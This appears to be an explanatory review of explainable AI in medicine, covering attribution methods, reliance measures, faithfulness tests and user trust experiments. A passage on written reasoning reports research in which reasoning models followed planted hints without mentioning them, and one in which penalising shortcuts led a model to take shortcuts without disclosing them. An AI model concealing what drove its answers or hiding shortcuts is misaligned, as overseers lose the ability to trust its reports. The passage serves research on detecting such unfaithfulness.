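# Do AI explanations improve trust and decisions in medicine and other high-stakes work?

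## What AI explanations are and how their help is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for showing people, in a form they can understand, why an AI model gave a particular output. Researchers developed these methods because the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, combine so many numbers in so many steps that even their builders cannot find the reason for a single answer by inspecting the model. Hospitals use such models to help diagnose disease and choose treatments, and banks use them to score loan applicants. A person usually makes the final decision in such work, and explanations are meant to improve that decision.

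An AI program might label a wrist X-ray "fracture" and overlay a heat map showing in red the region that most influenced that label. A reporting radiographer, who both takes X-rays and writes the reports on them, might have seen no break and would then have to decide whether to change her report. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of situation, measuring how different forms of AI feedback, including heat maps, affected clinicians' trust and their willingness to switch decisions.

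The heat map gives her a reason to change her mind if the red patch sits on a faint line that she missed, or to overrule the AI if the patch sits on an old healed injury or a marker someone left on the film. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulated-use study of lung nodules on CT scans, is based on the same expectation, that radiologists who see the reasoning behind a recommendation should judge better whether to trust it. But its hypotheses also predict that these radiologists will trust the system more and use its recommendations more often. A radiologist can follow an AI more often without getting any better at spotting its mistakes, and much of the disagreement about XAI comes from treating these two effects as one.

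*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto by computer scientists, philosophers and others, lists 27 open problems in nine categories. It finds no gold standard for what makes an explanation good. It also finds that many methods have never been tested with users. Of 127 works on one popular type of explanation, only 36 included any evaluation with people. Researchers disagree about whether trustworthiness is the goal of XAI or a broader quality that XAI is one part of. The most worrying problem for medicine is one the manifesto calls the "white-box paradox". A doctor may reject correct advice because the explanation looks irrelevant, or may be persuaded by the explanation for wrong advice and make an error she might not have made alone.

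### Types of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. For the rest, software computes an explanation after the fact, called a post-hoc explanation, but the model itself stays opaque.

The most common post-hoc approach for tables of patient data is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP is a widely used version. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's prediction as the payoff.

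Take an invented model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from blood lactate and blood pressure. Its average output over all patients, the base value, is 10%. For one patient with high lactate and low pressure it gives 50%, so the explanation has 40 percentage points to divide. Suppose the model's average output is 30% for patients with her lactate and 20% for patients with her blood pressure. Reveal lactate first and the estimate rises by 20 points, after which blood pressure adds another 20. Reveal blood pressure first and it adds 10, after which lactate adds 30. The Shapley value averages over both orders:

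- lactate: (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points
- blood pressure: (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points

The parts add up, since 10 + 25 + 15 = 50. With M features the same averaging gives feature *i* the score

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up feature scores, only this division has three properties together. The scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes never loses score.

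Those guarantees have limits that matter in patient care. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature and passes a billion at 30, so software estimates the scores, often by assuming that the inputs are independent, which lactate and blood pressure in a septic patient are not. A doctor also cannot conclude from "lactate, +25" that lowering the lactate would help the patient. The score describes how the model's output changed, and, as Longo and colleagues point out, ordinary post-hoc methods cannot separate the correlations a model has learned from causes.

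For images, feature attribution produces a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods. A typical image-recognition network passes a picture through layers of pattern detectors, and the last of these layers produces a set of small grids, each recording where in the picture a pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a chosen label, such as "pneumonia", would respond to a change in each grid. It weights the grids accordingly, adds them up and stretches the result over the original X-ray. The map is coarse because the grids have few cells. In the original human studies, Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, which is a different task from judging whether a particular prediction is right.

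Saliency maps can show that a model has learned the wrong thing. Longo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse photographs. But a map may not show which feature of the highlighted area the model used. In another of their examples, a heat map highlights the teeth in a photograph that a model has labelled "young adult", and nobody can tell whether the model responded to white teeth or to a smile. A radiologist has the same problem with a red patch over a lung. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists found feature attribution partly useful for checking lesions, but too shallow to explain the cancer stage the AI had assigned.

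Other explanations work by comparison. A system can retrieve similar cases, for example "these four moles from the archive look most like this one, and three were melanomas." It can also compare a new image with prototypes, which are typical examples or fragments that the model learned during training, as in "this part of the mammogram resembles this typical malignant mass." A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the output, such as "with a systolic blood pressure of 135 instead of 160, the model would have classed this patient as low risk." Counterfactuals are useful for deciding what to do next if the change is possible. A patient can't act on being told that she would be low-risk at the age of 40, even if it is true.

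Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasons: "The shadow in the right lower lung, together with the fever, suggests pneumonia." Such text is easy to read and can draw on medical knowledge that no heat map contains. An explanation of any type is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model actually computed, and plausible to the extent that it sounds right to its reader. A fluent paragraph can be highly plausible even when it misdescribes the model.

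A model that is readable by design avoids that problem. A short decision tree needs no separate explanation, and neither does a pneumonia score that adds one point each for confusion, fast breathing and an age over 64. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, calls such methods intrinsic. Scholars disagree about how much less accurate they are than opaque models. Some argue that the difference is small, in which case a hospital could use a readable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. Longo and colleagues report that extracting a simple tree from a complex model while keeping accuracy high is still an unsolved problem.

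### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation helped is to ask users whether they trust the system. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives a standard definition of trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that a human or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice.

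Their examples show why neither is good in itself. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See use the established terms misuse and disuse for these failures. They also explain why trust does not by itself determine what people do. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, and a doctor short of time may follow a program she doubts. In experiments, too, users' stated trust often doesn't match their behavior.

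Lee and See distinguish two ways trust can match a system's abilities. Calibration is the overall fit between trust and capability, while resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A radiographer who knows that her program is right 80% of the time, and trusts it about that much on every film, has good calibration and no resolution. She could learn the program's overall accuracy from its manual, but an explanation could add resolution by helping her tell which films the program is more likely to get right.

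Appropriate reliance means following advice only when it is better than one's own judgement. Overreliance, or automation bias, is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance, because a radiographer who had already found the fracture may agree with the AI without relying on it. So most experimenters ask for a first answer, show the advice, then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers distinguish four outcomes in cases where only the person or only the AI is right at first.

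| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates based on these counts. Relative AI reliance is correct AI reliance divided by the sum of correct AI reliance and incorrect self-reliance. Relative self-reliance is correct self-reliance divided by the sum of correct self-reliance and incorrect AI reliance. If a doctor starts out wrong on 20 scans that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 14 of them, her relative AI reliance is 0.70. If she starts out right on 10 scans that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 6 of them, her relative self-reliance is 0.60.

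Not all studies count this way, which makes published rates hard to compare. Suppose the radiographer misses a fracture, the AI misses it too, and she doesn't change her report. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional scheme that counts this as overreliance, while the scheme in the table leaves it out. Of their 22 studies, ten used the traditional scheme and ten used the one in the table.

When the answer is a number, researchers can use weight of advice, which measures how far a person moved towards the AI:

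weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's. A doctor who puts a patient's risk of readmission at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 35% has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points, which is a weight of 0.75. Zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's. It also doesn't show whether her final estimate is more accurate. If the patient's real risk was 20%, her weight would still be 0.75, even though the advice made her estimate worse.

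### Augmentation, synergy and team accuracy

Whether AI improves performance depends on the comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments), distinguished two standards. Human augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy, also called complementary performance, means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone.

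Augmentation is much easier to achieve, since a person can do it by copying a better machine. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers pooled newer experiments on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain, but fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had measured the AI alone, so the second figure is based on far less data, but the earlier meta-analysis found the same pattern in mostly older systems.

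A short formula shows where such results come from. Let A be the AI's accuracy. Let p be the share of final decisions that are right when the AI is right, and q the share that are right when the AI is wrong. Then

team accuracy = A·p + (1 − A)·q.

This restates the bookkeeping of Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Every right final decision is either a correct recommendation that the human kept or a wrong one that the human put right. The AI alone would have scored A, so the team beats it only if

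(1 − A)·q > A·(1 − p).

To do better than the AI alone, a person using it must correct more of its errors than she introduces by changing its right answers. This is hard when the AI is accurate, because it makes few errors she could correct and gives many right answers she could mistakenly change.

In an invented example, an AI reads 1,000 scans and is right on 800, so A = 0.80. With the AI's verdict alone, doctors have p = 0.90 and q = 0.30. Adding an explanation raises p to 0.96 and lowers q to 0.20.

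| | AI-only advice | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the AI is right (800 scans) | 720 | 768 |
| Right decisions when the AI is wrong (200 scans) | 60 | 40 |
| Team accuracy | 78% | 80.8% |

By the usual measure the explanation is a success, and it even raises the team's accuracy above the AI's own 80%. But the team improved because the doctors disagreed with the AI less often, and they now catch only 40 of its 200 errors, down from 60. They are therefore a weaker safeguard against AI mistakes, and if the errors they miss are missed cancers, the higher accuracy may not make up for them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this worry about experiments in which explanations improved performance. The gain may come from blind trust, in which case it is naive to speak of human oversight.

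The relative importance of p and q depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right 80% of the time, one point of p adds as much to team accuracy as four points of q. If the AI is right only 55% of the time, the same shift in doctors' behaviour lowers team accuracy from 63.0% to 61.8%. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of 62.5%. An explanation that looks helpful in a trial could therefore do harm in a hospital where the AI is less accurate because the patients differ from those it was trained on, even if doctors behave the same way.

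Schoeffer and colleagues extend this point with a hypothetical example of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, users follow half of its recommendations at random and score 50%. One explanation leads them to overrule every wrong recommendation, but also many right ones. Another leads them to follow every wrong recommendation and most of the right ones. Users score 60% with either explanation, so the two would look equally good in a paper that reported only accuracy, even though q is 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

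Real experiments can also leave it unclear where a gain came from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with no measurable fall in how often people overrode wrong advice. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

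Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations raised both p and q. XAI researchers hope for this result, and greater deference to the AI could not have produced it. Participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with advice from an AI that was right on six questions in ten. With the AI's answer alone, p was 62.5% and q was 27.5%. With an explanation from a language model added, p was 89.2% and q was 47.5%. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475, or 72.5%, with explanations, which matches the reported figure. Accuracy with the answer alone was 48.5%. Each group had only 20 people, and those who saw explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

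### Why an experiment needs three conditions

That 72.5% is higher than the AI's 60%, but it does not establish synergy, because nobody in the law school experiment answered the questions without AI. People working alone would probably have scored less than 72.5%, but this cannot be confirmed from the experiment.

Leaving out a group that gets AI advice without explanations weakens the case for explanations more than leaving out a group that gets no AI. Suppose a trial gives half its doctors no AI and the other half an AI with heat maps, and the doctors with heat maps do better. The heat maps may have contributed nothing, because advice from a good model would have helped without them, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Isolating the explanation's effect takes three conditions: no AI, AI advice alone, and AI advice with an explanation. Comparing the first two measures the effect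 of the advice, and comparing the last two measures what the explanation adds.

In a different experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve a series of visual puzzles, each under all three conditions. Participants got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The answer accounted for all of the nearly 12-point gain between the first and last conditions, but a researcher who compared only those two would have attributed it to "explainable AI". Adding the explanation did raise average confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

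Haag's meta-analysis separates the two comparisons for the same reason. It finds that AI advice with explanations is better than no support (4,589 participants), but offers only a small gain over AI advice alone (7,706 participants).

Even a study with all three conditions can mislead. The AI's advice has to be equally good with and without the explanation, or the comparison measures differences in the model rather than the effect of the explanation. Showing each person the case, then the AI's advice, then the explanation reveals every change of mind, but people may stick to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues also note that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI comes in. Using a separate group for each condition avoids this anchoring but requires more participants.

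AI-only advice can include more than a verdict. Many systems add a confidence figure, as in "fracture, 62%", which may by itself help a radiographer decide when to look twice. If an experiment gives one group only the verdict and another group the verdict with both a confidence figure and a heat map, it can't show which addition caused any difference between the groups.

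## Technical tests: do explanations describe the model?

A doctor can use an explanation to catch a model's error only if the explanation reflects what the model responded to. For example, a model might detect knee arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heat map would highlight the tag and expose the fault, but an unfaithful one might highlight the joint, which the doctor would take as a reason to trust the model. She could not spot the problem by looking at the map, because a faithful map of a good model would also highlight the joint.

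Researchers can check faithfulness by experimenting on the model, without recruiting users. In medicine they have rarely done so. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 used an explanation method, and only one formally measured the quality of the explanations.

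### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described the best-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They computed a saliency map for a picture of a bird, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

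Plain gradient maps, which score each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the output, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that lets only positive signals flow back through the network, gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces contours without any training.

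Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. As the model's layers were scrambled, the method's scores soon stopped agreeing with the original scores on which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. But the outline of the bird stayed visible after several layers had been scrambled, so someone judging the map by eye could have thought it was sound.

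*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against particular methods by finding that whether they pass depends on the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. But passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, not that the most strongly highlighted region mattered most.

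### Radiologists' outlines and hidden patches

A check that looks more clinical compares saliency maps with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. In a 2022 benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality, and researchers compared their outlines with maps from seven saliency methods and with outlines drawn independently by three other radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the first pair's outlines was on average 24% worse than the second group's, and 76% worse for lung lesions. It did worst on small and irregular abnormalities. Good classification didn't guarantee a good map. The model was excellent at recognising tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time.

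Comparing a heat map with the outline tests plausibility more than faithfulness. When a map misses the outline, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model used something outside the outline. To find out which, researchers have to alter the image. In a deletion test, they hide the hottest regions first and record the model's confidence, which should drop sharply early on if the map is faithful. In an insertion test, they start from an empty image and restore the hottest regions first, and a faithful map should make confidence recover quickly.

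The two kinds of test can come apart. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI scans. Some of the networks had an extra training objective that rewarded heat maps for staying consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. With that objective the hottest point fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, up from 27%, so a radiologist would probably have preferred the new maps. Faithfulness did not clearly improve:

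| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point inside tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network were right more than 94% of the time, but the map's hottest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier researchers had shown that a model can predict tumour type in this collection from parts of the image outside the tumour, including cues to which slice of the brain was chosen. Some of the maps that missed the tumour may therefore have correctly shown what the network used.

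Deletion tests have their own weakness, because the result depends on how the researcher hides a region. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency methods on breast MRI. When they blacked out patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random ordering of patches scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished the two. This is probably because a scan with black squares looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence falls whichever patches are blacked out first. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ordering 0.512. Changing how patches were hidden also changed which saliency method ranked first. Their model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking might not hold for a stronger model, but the way regions are hidden would probably still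 affect the result.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have done badly in these tests so far. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, hid them one at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. They compared these shifts with the model's attention map, which shows the parts of the image the model weighted most while answering. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlations were slightly negative on one collection of X-rays (−0.05 to −0.17) and about +0.06 on another. On the first collection, LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for the map to explain. In both collections, the maps were almost useless for identifying which patches affected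 the answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also stress that no method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's heat inside the radiologists' outlines. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the two ordinary X-ray classifiers they used as a positive control put only 21% of its heat there.

### Finding a cue nobody knows about

Developers often use explanations to discover that a model has learned a shortcut, like the copyright watermark on the horse photographs, but this is much easier when they already know where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known faults to see how well explanations would reveal them. In one case they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children below puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They then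 added the tag to other X-rays. A model counted as faulty if it switched its prediction to "pre-puberty" for more than 85% of these, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%. They repeated the procedure with a striped pattern and with a blurred background, and on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

If the investigator knew about the tag and tested an image that contained it, feature attribution usually highlighted it. The blur was hard to detect even then. If she didn't know about the cue and looked only at ordinary images, the explanations didn't reliably reveal it. Attribution maps also often highlighted the tag for normal models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model is using it.

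The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been warned about possible faults, the median rating for a faulty model on a five-point scale was 4 without explanations and 3 with them, which is hardly a rejection. Among those who had been warned, only one type of explanation brought the median down to 2. This type tests how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance, such as "striped pattern".

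*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may help detect unknown cues. It measures how much the explanations of a faulty model differ from those of a normal one, which can show that the explanations contain a usable signal. But a hospital that has bought a single model has no normal version to compare it with.

### When methods disagree

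Different attribution methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. The interviewees cared less about the exact scores than about which features came out on top, so the researchers defined several measures based on the top *k* features. The simplest is

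feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*.

If SHAP ranks a patient's lactate, blood pressure and age highest, and another method ranks lactate, age and temperature highest, the feature agreement is 2/3 because the lists share two of their three features. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position on both lists. Only lactate meets that condition here, so the rank agreement is 1/3.

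Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of the input. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed less on news articles, where every word is a feature, with rank agreement mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

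Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, while SHAP divides up the gap between this prediction and the average one. But users usually don't know which of these they need. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. Clinicians face the same problem with less training in the methods.

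*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both give misleading explanations.

### A mathematical limit on attribution

Some of these failures follow from the mathematics. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as both SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Completeness means that the scores add up to the gap between the average output and the patient's, as they did in the sepsis example. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

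These properties tie the score to patients who may be nothing like the one in question, which makes them less desirable than they sound. For example, a model whose only input is lactate might predict a 30% risk for a patient whose lactate is 4. If the average prediction over all patients is also 30%, SHAP gives lactate a score of zero, even though the prediction might drop to 10% if her lactate were 3.5. Another model might predict 30% for every lactate level between 3 and 5, while its average over all patients is 10%. Lactate then scores +20 points, although a small change in it would not change the prediction.

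The theorem generalises this. A user wants to know how the model behaves near one patient, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output, and sees only the attribution. Let sensitivity be her chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity her chance of ruling it out when it is absent, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. Then for any complete and linear method

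sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves exactly 1. The proof works by changing the model on inputs far from the patient's, which can produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near hers.

The theorem describes the worst case for flexible classes of models, such as neural networks. It doesn't hold for linear models, where attribution works well. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at finding features to which the model was sensitive. Simpler gradient methods and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

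They recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose that the output can't change faster than some known rate *L*, and that the user wants to detect any feature whose change by up to δ would move the output by at least ε. With *n* random trials her sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ,

and she never raises a false alarm. With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each trial has a 40% chance of success, so five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows steeply when features act together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. A computer can manage that for a table of laboratory values, but not for every pixel of a scan. The user also has to decide beforehand exactly what she wants to know, which a general-purpose bar chart of SHAP scores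 lets her avoid.

### Written reasoning

Language models need different tests, because their explanations are sentences. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but it may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers tested this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after researchers insert an error into a step, the model probably wasn't depending on that step.

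The more common test now is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint evidently influenced those, and count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a medical version, a referral note could suggest pneumonia, and the model might follow the note but discuss only the shadow on the X-ray in its explanation.

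Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often failed to mention the hints they had used, with disclosure rates as low as 25%, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). That paper extends the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and checks the reasoning separately from the final answer the user sees. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had changed the answer, 55.4% of responses mentioned the hint only in the reasoning, and 11.8% mentioned it nowhere. A user who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases. The count relies on keywords, so it may include reasoning that mentions a hint without acknowledging its effect.

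These rates vary with the model and the type of hint. *Lie to Me* cites work in which reasoning models disclosed hints considerably more often than models without a reasoning stage, though that work tested only hints about what the user believed. Other evidence suggests that the written reasoning omits information present in the network. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the network's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a second language model that read the whole chain of reasoning. After the chain was complete, the probes were more accurate than the second model.

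Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed then fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A hint test can show that an explanation left something out, but it can't show that the explanation is complete. A model that mentions the planted hint may still omit other influences that nobody tested.

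### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because an explanation that matched it in every case would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, the user doesn't know which one. Rudin and some other scholars also think that readable models lose little accuracy, at least on tables of meaningful data. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as the proprietary COMPAS score.

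This argument is strong where a good readable model exists. Its weak point is that it requires explanations to be completely faithful. A doctor who wants to know whether the hospital tag affected one prediction only needs a reliable answer to that question. Readable models are also harder to build for images than for laboratory values. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* finds a strong case for readable models when performance is comparable, but concludes that post-hoc methods are still needed to audit the opaque models that hospitals already use.

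People may not use an explanation even when they can read it. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. The explanations were as faithful as possible, because each was the model itself.

The technical tests can't detect this kind of failure. They can rule out a heat map that doesn't depend on the network, or a paragraph that leaves out the real reason for an answer. But a better deletion score doesn't show whether doctors will overrule more of the AI's errors or keep more of its correct advice. Measuring that requires experiments in which people make the decisions.

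## Experiments on trust: what users say and what they do

Many researchers expected people to trust a model more once they could see its reasons. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* by asking people how much they trusted an AI and observing how often they followed it. They also varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations were faithful.

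### Nine versions of a tweet filter

Participants played the administrator of a company's social media page aimed at 15- to 20-year-olds. They first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive on their own. Then they labelled the same 15 tweets again, this time with an AI's labels shown, but were told the tweets were "very similar" to the first batch. This let the researchers see which answers each person changed. Of 327 people recruited online, 286 gave valid data, or about 32 for each of nine versions of the system.

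The nine versions combined three classifiers with three kinds of explanation. The best classifier, a neural network, was right on 97% of test tweets. The researchers made a mediocre classifier by flattening the word weights of a simpler model until its accuracy was 76%. They made a terrible one by training the first network on reversed labels, so that it was right only 3% of the time.

The explanations highlighted four words in each tweet. The faithful version highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, and the nonsensical version highlighted words chosen at random. The third version highlighted nothing. To check faithfulness, the researchers fed each classifier only the highlighted words. With the faithful highlights, each classifier gave the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% with random words.

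The researchers measured stated trust by averaging answers to 19 questionnaire items on topics such as the system's reliability and predictability. They measured behavioural trust by counting how often participants who had first labelled a tweet correctly switched to the classifier's wrong label.

| Classifier's accuracy | Explanation | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
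| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |

Accuracy affected stated trust more than explanations did. Users reported more trust in every version of the best classifier than in any version of the mediocre one, and the terrible classifier ranked last in all its versions. Explanations did not raise stated trust in any of the three. Random highlights lowered it for the mediocre classifier, and even faithful highlights lowered it for the best one. Papenmeier and colleagues suspect that people expect human-like reasons and are disappointed by highlighted words that have only a statistical link to offensiveness.

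Participants also rated the terrible classifier as much less predictable than the best one. The two were equally predictable, because the terrible classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one. Anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 97% of the time. The questionnaire item on predictability seems to have measured how often people thought the system was wrong.

With the best classifier, people who saw no explanations reported the most trust but rarely followed its mistakes. Those shown faithful explanations followed the mistakes six times as often, despite reporting less trust. This may be because people answer questionnaires attentively but accept advice half-automatically. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others, in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even an empty one. The quality of the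 reason mattered only when complying had larger consequences.

The 36% figure is uncertain, though. The best classifier gave each participant about one chance to follow a mistake, so in a group of 32, 36% is roughly 11 people and 6% is two. Nobody sorted the tweets twice without an AI, so some of the switching may be ordinary inconsistency. In some groups, people abandoned up to 7% of the correct answers that the classifier had agreed with. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and ask for further validation of the measure.

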